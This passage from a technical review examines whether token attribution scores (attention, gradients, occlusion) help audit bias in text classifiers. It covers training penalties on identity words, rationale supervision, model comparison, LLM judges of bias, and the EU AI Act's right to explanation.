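*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) observes that attention heads differ in their roles and usefulness, and suggests that attribution may need to account for this. In GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues found that one head had by far the largest effect on a planted bias. If Qwen3-4B handles identity words in a few heads, averaging over its many heads would obscure their contribution. An auditor could choose or weight the heads using comments with known swap results, then test the choice on new comments. This would require swaps for only a sample of comments.

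Rollout and flow also favour early tokens in decoders. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, with causal attention alone, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. Letting each token attend only to a small window of nearby tokens slows this convergence. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that large trained models don't collapse in this way.

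Standard rollout exaggerates the influence of early tokens, so an identity word's score may depend largely on its position in the comment, which has little to do with whether the prediction is fair. That could explain rollout's 0.02. Flow may have the same bias, which Metzger and colleagues could not remove in GPT-2.

The position hypothesis would be fairly easy to test by running Herasimchyk and colleagues' corrected version of rollout on the same 4,000 race comments and checking whether the correlation rises above chance. If it stayed near 0.02, position bias would not be the main problem, and the prompt or the averaging over heads would be more likely causes.

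## Can training change the explanation while the bias stays?

Training can change the explanation while leaving the bias in place. Developers can train a classifier to have low attribution scores on identity words, and this often makes it fairer by some measures. On BERT, penalties on attention scores reduced bias well, but attention then became much worse at flagging the remaining unfair predictions. Training attention to match the words that people highlight changes the explanation a great deal but, in the clearest test so far, hardly affects fairness.

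### Penalising the score of an identity word

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT to detect hate speech while keeping the scores of identity words close to zero. They used 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and a list of 25 identity words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". Training normally minimises a task loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. They added a penalty to it:

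$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $S$ is the list of identity words, $\phi(w)$ is the sampling-and-occlusion score of word $w$ in text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the score is squared, the penalty is as high for a large negative score as for a large positive one.

To count false positives, they ran the classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain identity words and presumably no hate speech. They compared the penalty with two alternatives, deleting the identity words altogether and penalising ordinary occlusion scores. These are averages over ten training runs, in percent, where F1 combines precision and recall:

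| Training | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| Sampling-and-occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Sampling-and-occlusion penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

The stronger sampling-and-occlusion penalty reduced false positives on news articles from 22% to 10%. Deleting the words reduced them about as much, but the classifier then missed more hate speech.

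The classifier can still make some use of identity words under the penalty because sampling-and-occlusion averages a word's effect over contexts. Suppose "Muslims" raises the hate score by 2 in hostile contexts and lowers it by 2 in friendly ones. Its average effect is zero, so the penalty is zero. An occlusion penalty would apply to the word's effect in every text, which may be why it reduced precision more.

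After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in a ranking of words by average sampling-and-occlusion score. This is weak evidence that the classifier became fairer, since the training directly targeted that score. The test on news articles is better evidence because it measures the classifier's decisions on text from another source.

The gain on news articles may depend on the training data. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with largely the same code. For classifiers trained on Gab posts, accuracy on the articles rose from 70.5% to 74.6% with the weaker penalty, a small rise compared with the variation between runs. For classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4% with the stronger penalty, but Purohit and colleagues found a fall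 from 91.9% to 90.9%. They did not test the stronger penalty on Gab, where the original effect was largest.

### Which kinds of bias fell

False positives on news articles don't show whether a classifier treats groups differently. Wang and colleagues measured group disparity and individual unfairness after training BERT and RoBERTa with a similar loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}$$

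The second term is the average reliance on all the sensitive tokens in a text, as measured by the explanation method being tested. Training requires the gradient of the reliance score, which is hard to compute for DeepLift, DecompX and KernelSHAP, so they left those methods out. For occlusion, they masked all the sensitive tokens at once and penalised the change in probability.

They chose $\alpha$ using the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the bias measure, both in percentage points. For a classifier with 79% accuracy and an individual unfairness of 3.6 points, one point of accuracy counts about as much as 1.5 points of unfairness. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each bias measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different models.

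The gap in false negative rates improved most consistently, falling substantially for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, the gap in accuracy fell for gender, and all the group disparities fell for religion. Most methods reduced accuracy little or not at all, and one version of the gradient penalty raised it for gender. Penalties on attention and attention flow did well on BERT, while input times gradient balanced accuracy and fairness well on both encoders. The researchers measured these improvements from error rates and swaps, so the results don't depend on trusting any explanation.

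Training with a penalty on integrated gradients improved some fairness measures but worsened another, so a developer who reported only false negatives could present it as a clear success. The gap in false negative rates on race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy dropped by about one point. Individual unfairness fell only from 3.6 to 3.0 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3, even in the model chosen to keep that gap small.

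Combining a penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further. On race, it was 0.55 points for BERT trained on swapped copies of the comments and 2.76 for BERT with an L2 penalty on input times gradient. Using both reduced it to 0.21. With an L1 penalty, the version that corresponds to mean scores, the combination reached 0.001. Such a low figure needs checking, because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would score zero. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so we can't rule this out.

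Penalties also seem to work with a short word list. When the penalty covered only five pronouns, gender bias fell slightly less than when it covered the full vocabulary, and accuracy held up better.

### Testing the scores again after training

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the scores could still flag unfair predictions. They recomputed each method's fairness correlation on the BERT models trained to reduce individual unfairness on race, and compared it with the correlation on the ordinary model.

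Attention-based scores lost much of their correlation, with the largest drops in models trained with attention penalties. The correlation for integrated gradients also fell when the penalty used gradients. Correlations changed little for occlusion and for the L2 versions of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLift, and some rose. They also changed little for the mean versions of the gradient and DeepLift, but those were already close to zero.

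Attention had become worse at detecting the unfairness that remained, which occlusion could still detect. If attention had done worse only because less unfairness was left, occlusion would probably have done worse too.

This retest covered only BERT and racial bias. It also tested only whether scores still rise and fall with unfairness, not whether a score of a given size still indicates the same amount of unfairness. Training could shrink every score without changing the correlation, and an auditor who flags comments that score above 0.2 would then flag far fewer. This may explain why Dimanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in an earlier study. According to Wang and colleagues, that study examined only the size of the scores, not their relationship to fairness.

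### Why a training target becomes weaker evidence

A low score is evidence of fairness only if fair predictions get low scores more often than unfair ones do. Suppose 10% of a classifier's predictions are unfair. In the ordinary model, 80% of fair predictions and 20% of unfair ones have a low score on the identity word, so a prediction with a low score has about a 3% chance of being unfair. Now suppose training lowers nearly all the scores, so that 98% of fair predictions and 90% of unfair ones have a low score, while 10% of predictions are still unfair. A prediction with a low score now has about a 9% chance of being unfair, barely below the 10% rate for all predictions.

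Training can change the explanation while the bias stays because the classifier can reduce the penalty in two equally effective ways. It can stop depending on the identity word, or it can keep depending on it in a way that the score doesn't measure. If the word helps predict the labels in the training data, as "gay" did in the Wikipedia comments, the second way also gives a lower task loss.

Attention scores are especially prone to this problem. BERT mixes information between positions, so information from the identity word can still reach the classification token even when the word's attention weight is lower.

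An occlusion score is harder to lower without changing behaviour. The effect of swapping two words is the difference between their occlusion scores, so it can't exceed the sum of the scores' sizes. If masking "woman" changes the probability by at most 0.02, and masking "man" in the same sentence does too, then swapping them changes it by at most 0.04. Low attention weights don't limit the effect of a swap in this way. Even with occlusion, the effect is guaranteed to be small only for texts where both scores are low, and training penalises only the word that appears in each comment, so the other word's score may stay high.

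It is less clear why gradient-based penalties harmed integrated gradients but not the L2 versions of simpler gradient methods. Until someone explains this, it seems safer for auditors to ask which score a developer trained on and avoid the whole family of methods it belongs to. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, add that developers can mask biased predictions by deliberately training models to show low scores on sensitive words.

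Explanations can also change when the training doesn't target them. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal version of BERT to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were allegedly violated in a case. They added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent different groups are. In five training runs, the penalty didn't reduce disparities by gender or ethnicity, and accuracy stayed about the same, but SHAP explanations did worse on sufficiency in every run.

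A control penalty that used shuffled word pairs, and so had no connection to those stereotypes, worsened sufficiency in the same way. An auditor who saw only the change in explanations might have concluded that the stereotype penalty was reducing bias.

### Spreading attention without a word list

A penalty on identity words can miss any group that isn't on the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, avoid lists by training every token to spread its attention widely. They measure the spread by entropy. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over heads and rescaled, then for a text of $n$ tokens

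$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. In a four-token text, a token that attends equally to all four has an entropy of 1.39. A token that puts 97% of its weight on itself would have an entropy of 0.17. (The rescaling is a second softmax, which raises the 0.17 to 1.28, so the differences that training acts on are quite small.)

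The reasoning is that a classifier overreacts to "girl" when it processes the word with too little context. To test this, the researchers used template sentences in which each identity term appears equally often in hateful and harmless versions. The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one about the same group, where 50 is chance:

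| Training | Misogyny, English | Misogyny, Italian | General hate speech, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 47.3 | 69.4 |
| Kennedy and colleagues' penalty | 78.1 | 45.5 | 56.2 |
| The same penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Entropy term | 80.1 | 48.6 | 74.3 |

The third row shows how much a list-based penalty depends on its list. With "woman" and "women" missing from a list of 24 terms, the penalty did slightly worse than no penalty. The entropy term did best in all three columns, but its small lead in Italian means little because every method scored below chance there.

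Wang and colleagues later tested the entropy term on individual unfairness, and the results were much less encouraging. On Civil Comments, it lowered average unfairness in only one of twelve combinations of model and bias type and raised it in ten. On Jigsaw, it lowered average unfairness in six of twelve. The template test measures whether a classifier can tell hateful from harmless sentences about one group, and a classifier can get better at that while still giving two groups different scores.

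Attanasio and colleagues also use entropy to find suspicious words in an ordinary model, by listing those with the lowest average entropy over the training data. For English misogyny, the ten lowest included "girls", "shut", "stupid" and "trying", along with several slurs. This could help an auditor who has no word list, though the researchers warn against treating the results as complete. Low entropy shows that the model drew on few other words when it processed "girls", but not how much its decision depended on that word.

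After entropy training, attention scores are also harder to use in an audit. If the training fully succeeded, each token in a ten-token comment would get a weight of 0.1, whether the classifier was biased or not.

### Training attention to match human highlights

Some datasets include rationales, the words that annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, use rationales to train one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Their method, supervised rational attention, adds a second term to the loss:

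$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - r_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the weight that the classification token gives to token $i$ in that head, and $r_i$ is 1 if annotators highlighted the token and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. At test time, the same head provides the explanation.

On HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 English posts, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 100 raised a measure of overlap with human highlights from 0.02 to 0.57. The score for telling toxic from normal posts that mention the same group, where 0.5 is chance, stayed between 0.71 and 0.72. The training therefore changed the explanations substantially but had almost no effect on this measure of fairness. Results on a Portuguese dataset were almost the same.

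Supervised rational attention scored worse on that measure than published results for ordinary BERT (0.71 against 0.76), which Eilertsen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between explanation and fairness. But their own model scored about the same with $\alpha$ at zero, so the difference probably comes from something else in the setup. On another measure, which falls when a classifier misses toxic posts about identity groups, their model scored 0.84 and published BERT 0.76, but this comparison has the same problem.

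Mathew and colleagues, who created HateXplain, had earlier trained BERT's attention on rationales with a different loss and got the opposite pattern. In the published comparison, the fairness measure rose from 0.76 to 0.81, while overlap with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12.

The more plausible highlights were not clearly more faithful either. Compared with ordinary BERT, comprehensiveness worsened from 0.45 to 0.42, while sufficiency improved from 0.06 to −0.01. The training acts directly on only one attention head, and the classifier's output can still depend on the others.

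A high weight in this head can therefore mislead an auditor about bias. In one post, where a speaker uses a reclaimed racial slur for a friend, the head put 99% of its weight on the slur, yet the classifier correctly rated the post as inoffensive. The head had learned to give high weight to the kind of word annotators highlight in hateful posts. These words can include ordinary group names, such as "refugees" in a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes.

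### When plausible highlights and causes come apart

Chen and colleagues used rationale training to test whether more plausible explanations are also more faithful. They again classified news sentences as slanted or neutral, using a loss that compares last-layer attention to the words experts marked.

Rationale training did not reliably achieve even its direct aim. The plausibility columns below show how often last-layer attention ranked a marked word above an unmarked one before and after training. The next paragraphs explain retention, a causal measure.

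| Model | Plausibility, ordinary | Plausibility, trained | Retention, ordinary | Retention, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| BERT large | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Plausibility fell in both BERT models and rose in both RoBERTa models. The loss may be part of the problem, because experts marked fewer than two words in a typical slanted sentence of 31 tokens. Suppose they marked two. If all the attention goes to a separator token, the average squared error is 3/31, or about 0.10. If both marked words get the maximum weight of 1 and nearly all the others get 0.4, the error is about 0.14. The first pattern has the lower loss, although only the second ranks the marked words first.

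To measure what caused the predictions, Chen and colleagues masked the marked words and then restored the original activity of the most influential attention heads. Slanted and neutral sentences originally differed in predicted probability, and retention is the share of that difference that restoring the heads brought back. The table shows retention with 30 heads restored. A high value means that a small part of the network carries most of the information needed for the prediction.

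Retention and plausibility did not consistently change together. In RoBERTa large, rationale training made all three attention-based scores tested more plausible, but retention fell from 0.07 to 0.03. In BERT base, plausibility fell and retention stayed the same. Both rose only in RoBERTa base.

The retention figures are shaky. The researchers measured them with a separate linear classifier attached to each network. For the ordinary BERT large, the original difference between slanted and neutral sentences was only 0.016, so a retention of 0.92 means the heads restored a difference of 0.015. With such small differences and only eight trained configurations, the study can't establish that plausibility and causal importance are unrelated. It does give examples of training that made the highlights look better without making the heads behind the prediction easier to find.

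## Do the scores help an auditor compare models or judge single decisions?

Token scores don't reliably show which of several models is fairest, but they can help an auditor decide which of one model's predictions to check. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient was better at detecting unfair predictions than two language models that judged the same predictions. Highlighted words may also help human reviewers, though the evidence is limited. European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't mention token scores.

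### Choosing the fairest model

Developers often have several versions of a classifier and have to pick one. These are the seven versions of BERT that Wang and colleagues compared on race in Civil Comments, with accuracy in percent and the other columns in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy | Individual unfairness | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4 | 3.17 | 10.0 |
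| Groups balanced | 79.3 | 3.79 | 10.5 |
| Groups and classes balanced | 78.0 | 4.43 | 10.6 |
| Swapped copies added | 76.8 | 0.50 | 18.5 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 3.43 | 10.8 |
| Entropy term | 79.2 | 2.95 | 11.7 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8 | 3.83 | 8.0 |

The fairest version depends on the measure, most clearly for training on swapped copies.

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations could find the version with the lowest individual unfairness. For each version $M$, they averaged the size of the sensitive token reliance over $n$ validation comments, which they kept separate from the test comments:

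$$\bar{R}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\mathrm{reliance}_M(x_i)\right|$$

The validation sets had 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion. The researchers ranked the versions by $\bar{R}$ and compared this order with the order by individual unfairness on the test comments. They did the same for the decoder-only models, where the four "versions" were one network with four different prompts. The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation,

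$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $k$ is the number of versions and $d$ is the difference between a version's places in the two rankings. If a ranking is correct except that two neighbours have changed places, $\rho$ is 0.96 with seven versions but only 0.80 with four.

The baseline ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the validation comments. No explanation method consistently did as well. The L2 gradient ranked the BERT versions well for race and religion, and occlusion ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts well for gender and religion, but neither was reliable across models and types of bias. For decoder-only models, the baseline got the order exactly right. It was also best at putting the fairest version at or near the top.

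The baseline has an advantage because it measures the same quantity as the test, but on different comments. However, it needs swaps, which an auditor may not have. Without them, the auditor would have to know in advance which explanation method works for this model and this type of bias. The results don't suggest a rule for choosing a method, and finding out which one works would require swaps.

Explanations also did not reliably predict group disparities. Wang and colleagues tested whether the difference in average reliance between groups predicted the gap in accuracy. They also calculated this difference separately for toxic and non-toxic predictions to predict the gaps in error rates. None of these measures did better than chance.

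However, measuring the gaps directly on the validation comments didn't beat chance either, so this failure is weak evidence against explanations in particular. The validation sets were probably too small. Even with 500 comments per group and 78% accuracy, the gap in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points, while the gaps of the seven BERT versions on the test comments ranged only from 0 to 3.1 points. Some of that error shifts all the versions' gaps together, but the rest could easily change their order.

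### Why scores don't carry over between models

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change the scores as well as the model's behaviour. If so, the scores can still be useful for comparing two comments within one model even when they don't work for comparing two models.

This could happen with attention scores. One of the prompts for Qwen3-4B includes a toxic and a harmless example for each group, which adds four comments to every input about race. Attention weights sum to 1, so the examples probably take weight away from the comment being classified and lower the score of its identity word. Yet individual unfairness on race rose from 2.55 to 3.18 points with this prompt. An auditor who chose the prompt with the least attention on identity words could therefore choose a less fair one.

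Plain gradients depend on the scale of a classifier's embeddings. Suppose one classifier represents "woman" by the number 1 and multiplies it by 6, while another represents it by 10 and multiplies it by 0.6. If every other word differs in the same way, the two classifiers give identical outputs for every text, but the gradient is ten times larger in the first. The scale is the same for every comment within a classifier, so it doesn't affect how the comments rank. It matters most when comparing models that learned their embeddings separately, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Differences in scale can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B, because the four prompts share one set of embeddings.

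Occlusion doesn't have this problem, because its scores are changes in probability and mean the same thing in every model. It can still rank models wrongly because it removes words instead of replacing them. Suppose that in model A, masking "woman" or "man" lowers the probability of "toxic" by 0.30. In model B, masking "woman" lowers it by 0.10 and masking "man" has no effect. Model A has much higher average reliance (0.30 against 0.05 if the two words are equally common), but swapping the words changes the probability only in model B, by 0.10.

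Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another summary of the scores might work better than the average. It would need testing on models whose unfairness is already known.

### Do fairer models have better explanations?

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found no sign that an auditor who picks the model with the most sensible-looking explanations will get a fairer model.

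They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise five medical professions from biographies and, separately, to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. Besides an ordinary classifier, they trained versions with up to five methods meant to promote fairness. Three further versions selected part of the text and then classified it from that part alone, so the selected words were a faithful explanation by design.

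They measured fairness as the gap in F1 between men and women, or between cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states. For the biographies, they measured how many of the words that people had highlighted were also among the explanation's top words. For the court cases, they used paragraphs that an automatic procedure had marked as relevant.

Among the biography classifiers, the ordinary one had the best agreement with human highlights, 52%, and a gap of 2.0 points. A version trained to avoid overconfident outputs had the smallest gap, 1.0 point, and 49% agreement. For court cases, one of the selecting versions raised agreement from 49% to 57%, but its gap was 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary classifier.

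Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent, but their evidence is too weak to show this. In their figures, the rank correlation between gap and agreement is −0.13 across the nine biography classifiers and about 0.2 across the eight court classifiers. With so few classifiers, even a moderate relationship could go unnoticed. Still, an auditor who picked the classifier with the most plausible explanations would not have picked the one with the smallest gap for either task.

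Measuring reliance on gender words can also miss bias. One of the fairness methods replaced pronouns and titles with neutral ones and names with a placeholder, so the classifier's reliance on those words was necessarily zero. On the real biographies, it still had the largest gap of all nine classifiers, 4.2 points.

The same method did best on an artificial version of the data in which every nurse in the training set was a woman and every surgeon a man. Its gap was 0.4 points, compared with 11.3 for the ordinary classifier. The other classifiers didn't recognise a single male nurse, and their explanations gave high scores to words such as "she", "her" and "he". High scores on gender words were therefore a good warning when those words nearly determined the label. On the real data, where the link was weaker, low scores on gender words did not mean a smaller gap.

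### Can people spot bias from highlighted words?

Even if scores can't rank models automatically, a person might use them to judge a single decision. Wang and colleagues tested this with six annotators and 48 comments about race that the models had classified correctly, 24 from BERT and 24 from Qwen3-4B. The annotators read each comment, decided whether it was toxic, and then saw three explanations, either all with signs or all without. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

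The middle column shows the correlation between perceived bias and individual unfairness:

| Explanation | Correlation | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute occlusion | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.078 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the L2 version of input times gradient easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them recognise unfair predictions. Attention was the hardest to interpret but among the most helpful for recognising them. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people judge an explanation partly by whether it looks sensible.

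Most of the differences are uncertain. If each comment counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.13 to 0.62 for attention and −0.17 to 0.39 for the L2 version of input times gradient. The correlation for attention was 0.64 on toxic comments alone, but 0.14 on only the ratings with an interpretability of at least 3. Such large changes are a reason not to choose a method based on this table.

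Four of the six annotators said that explanations without signs were less noisy and so helped them more. The results for the two versions of occlusion, which differ only in sign, weakly support this.

The study also doesn't report a condition in which people judged bias without an explanation. Annotators may have rated the comment as highly biased because they noticed a hostile remark about Black people in it, whatever the highlights showed. The correlations therefore don't show that the explanations improved anyone's judgment.

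Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring exactly this improvement. If $B$ is the average quality of people's decisions with an explanation and $B_{\neg E}$ is the average quality without one, the behavioural value of the explanation is

$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg E}$$

They apply the measure to an earlier experiment in which people used an AI system's predictions to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), but randomly highlighted words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words LIME chose. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or trust the system's prediction more.

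In a second experiment, on product review sentiment, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

These experiments didn't ask people to detect bias, so explanations could still be more useful in an audit. A better test would randomly assign auditors to see the comment and prediction alone, with random highlights, or with real scores. Researchers could then check whether the auditors correctly predicted which decisions a swap would change.

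### Flagging predictions automatically

An auditor can also ask a language model to judge a prediction. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with gradient scores on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI.

Each judge was questioned in two ways. For a direct verdict, it was asked whether stereotypes or biases related to race had influenced the previous answer. For a word list, it was asked for the five or ten words that had most influenced that answer, and the prediction was flagged if the list included a sensitive token. The gradient method flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 scores on a sensitive token.

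Unfairness in this table is the average individual unfairness in percentage points, and the last column, which follows from the others, is the share of all measured unfairness that the flagged predictions contain:

| Method | Predictions flagged | Unfairness, flagged | Unfairness, others | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B, verdict | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | under 0.1% |
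| GPT-OSS-120B, verdict | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |

Qwen3-4B's direct judgments of its own predictions were misleading, because it flagged only predictions of "toxic", and those were almost perfectly fair. Using its word lists worked better, but this flagged about as many predictions as the gradient did and still missed more than a quarter of the unfairness. Asking for ten words instead of five weakened the correlation with unfairness for both judges.

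The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts is less direct, because GPT-OSS-120B flagged a fifth as many predictions as the gradient did. Its 399 flagged predictions had an average unfairness of 4.42, while 399 drawn at random from the gradient's top half would average about 5.02. The 399 with the highest gradient scores would probably average even more, so an auditor with little time, who could find a shorter list more useful, could shorten the gradient's list instead.

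Both judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so a current model might do better. They also had to guess from the text, because they could not see the network's internal activity and did not run swapped versions of the comment. The wording of the question may also have handicapped GPT-OSS-120B, which apparently had to reflect on "your previous answer" when the answer was Qwen3-4B's. A judge that could write swapped comments and run the classifier on them would in effect be doing a swap test.

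The gradient was not compared with the classifier's own confidence, which may explain part of the gradient's success. An auditor could flag the 2,000 least confident predictions without computing any explanation. If those predictions contained nearly as much of the unfairness as the ones the gradient flags, the gradient would add little.

Even in the half that the gradient flagged, predictions moved by an average of only 5.02 points, so at most 10% of them can have moved by 50 points or more. An auditor who called every flagged prediction unfair would mostly be wrong.

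### Does EU law require token scores?

Wang and colleagues write that laws such as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act often mandate input-based explanations. The Act's right to explanation is narrower than they suggest and doesn't prescribe a technique.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Token scores could form part of such an explanation, but so could a plain description of how the organisation used the system and why it decided as it did.

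The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The right would probably cover a classifier that ranks job applications, but probably not an ordinary filter for toxic comments, even if the filter treated groups unfairly.

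Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to apply formally already, but it will probably have little effect before that date. Even then, the Act will generally cover systems that were on the market earlier only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

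The amending law may help direct tests of fairness more than Article 86 helps the use of token scores. Comparing error rates between groups of people can require data on their ethnicity or religion, which EU law protects strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply.

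Token scores also fall short of what an affected person needs. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Suppose a classifier rejects a job application that mentions a "women's chess club", and "women's" has the highest score. The applicant has a reason to ask questions, but the employer can reply that "men's" would have scored just as high. The applicant would have a much stronger case if the classifier accepted the same application with "women's" changed to "men's".

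## Which kinds of bias do token scores miss?

Token scores work best when a classifier reacts to a group word that is on the auditor's list. They can miss a cue that nobody thought of, a word that stands in for the group, or a dialect whose features run through a whole comment. Even for a listed word, one explanation is weak evidence of how often the classifier makes the same mistake. Tests that edit the text and run the classifier again help with some of these problems, but they can only reveal bias related to the edits that a person or a language model proposes.

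### Cues nobody thought of

An auditor usually doesn't know what a good explanation should highlight, unlike a researcher who has planted a word in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some classifiers on images in which one class carried an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as dependent on the mark if adding it to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as normal if each mark moved fewer than 10%.

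The researchers then compared heat maps from four gradient methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, the plain gradient's map scored 0.65 for the classifier that used the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it. On dog photographs, the classifier that used the tag scored lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.76 for the one that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the classifier used it.

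An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may see only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the dependent and normal classifiers' maps for such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the plain gradient's maps for the two classifiers had a similarity of only 0.37 on hand X-rays, which is weak by their rule of thumb. But an auditor has no normal version of the classifier for comparison, and the maps of two normal classifiers might differ just as much.

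They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that depended on an irrelevant mark, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw gradient heat maps. Warning participants about possible marks changed neither median. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both the warning and a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

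Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain the missing information even if people can't see it. Using two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes, they trained 100 dependent classifiers and 100 normal ones for each type of mark. They then trained a detector to predict from a single explanation which kind of classifier it came from, and tested the detector on classifiers left out of its training.

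With integrated gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. On the second collection, it was right at least 98% of the time even for unmarked images from unrelated classes, whose heat maps showed nothing a person would notice.

This is good evidence that the information is there, but the marks were not really unknown. Each detector learned from classifiers with the same mark it later had to detect, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on stripes would detect a square. Doing the same for toxicity would mean training many filters with and without a particular prejudice, which requires knowing beforehand which prejudice to look for.

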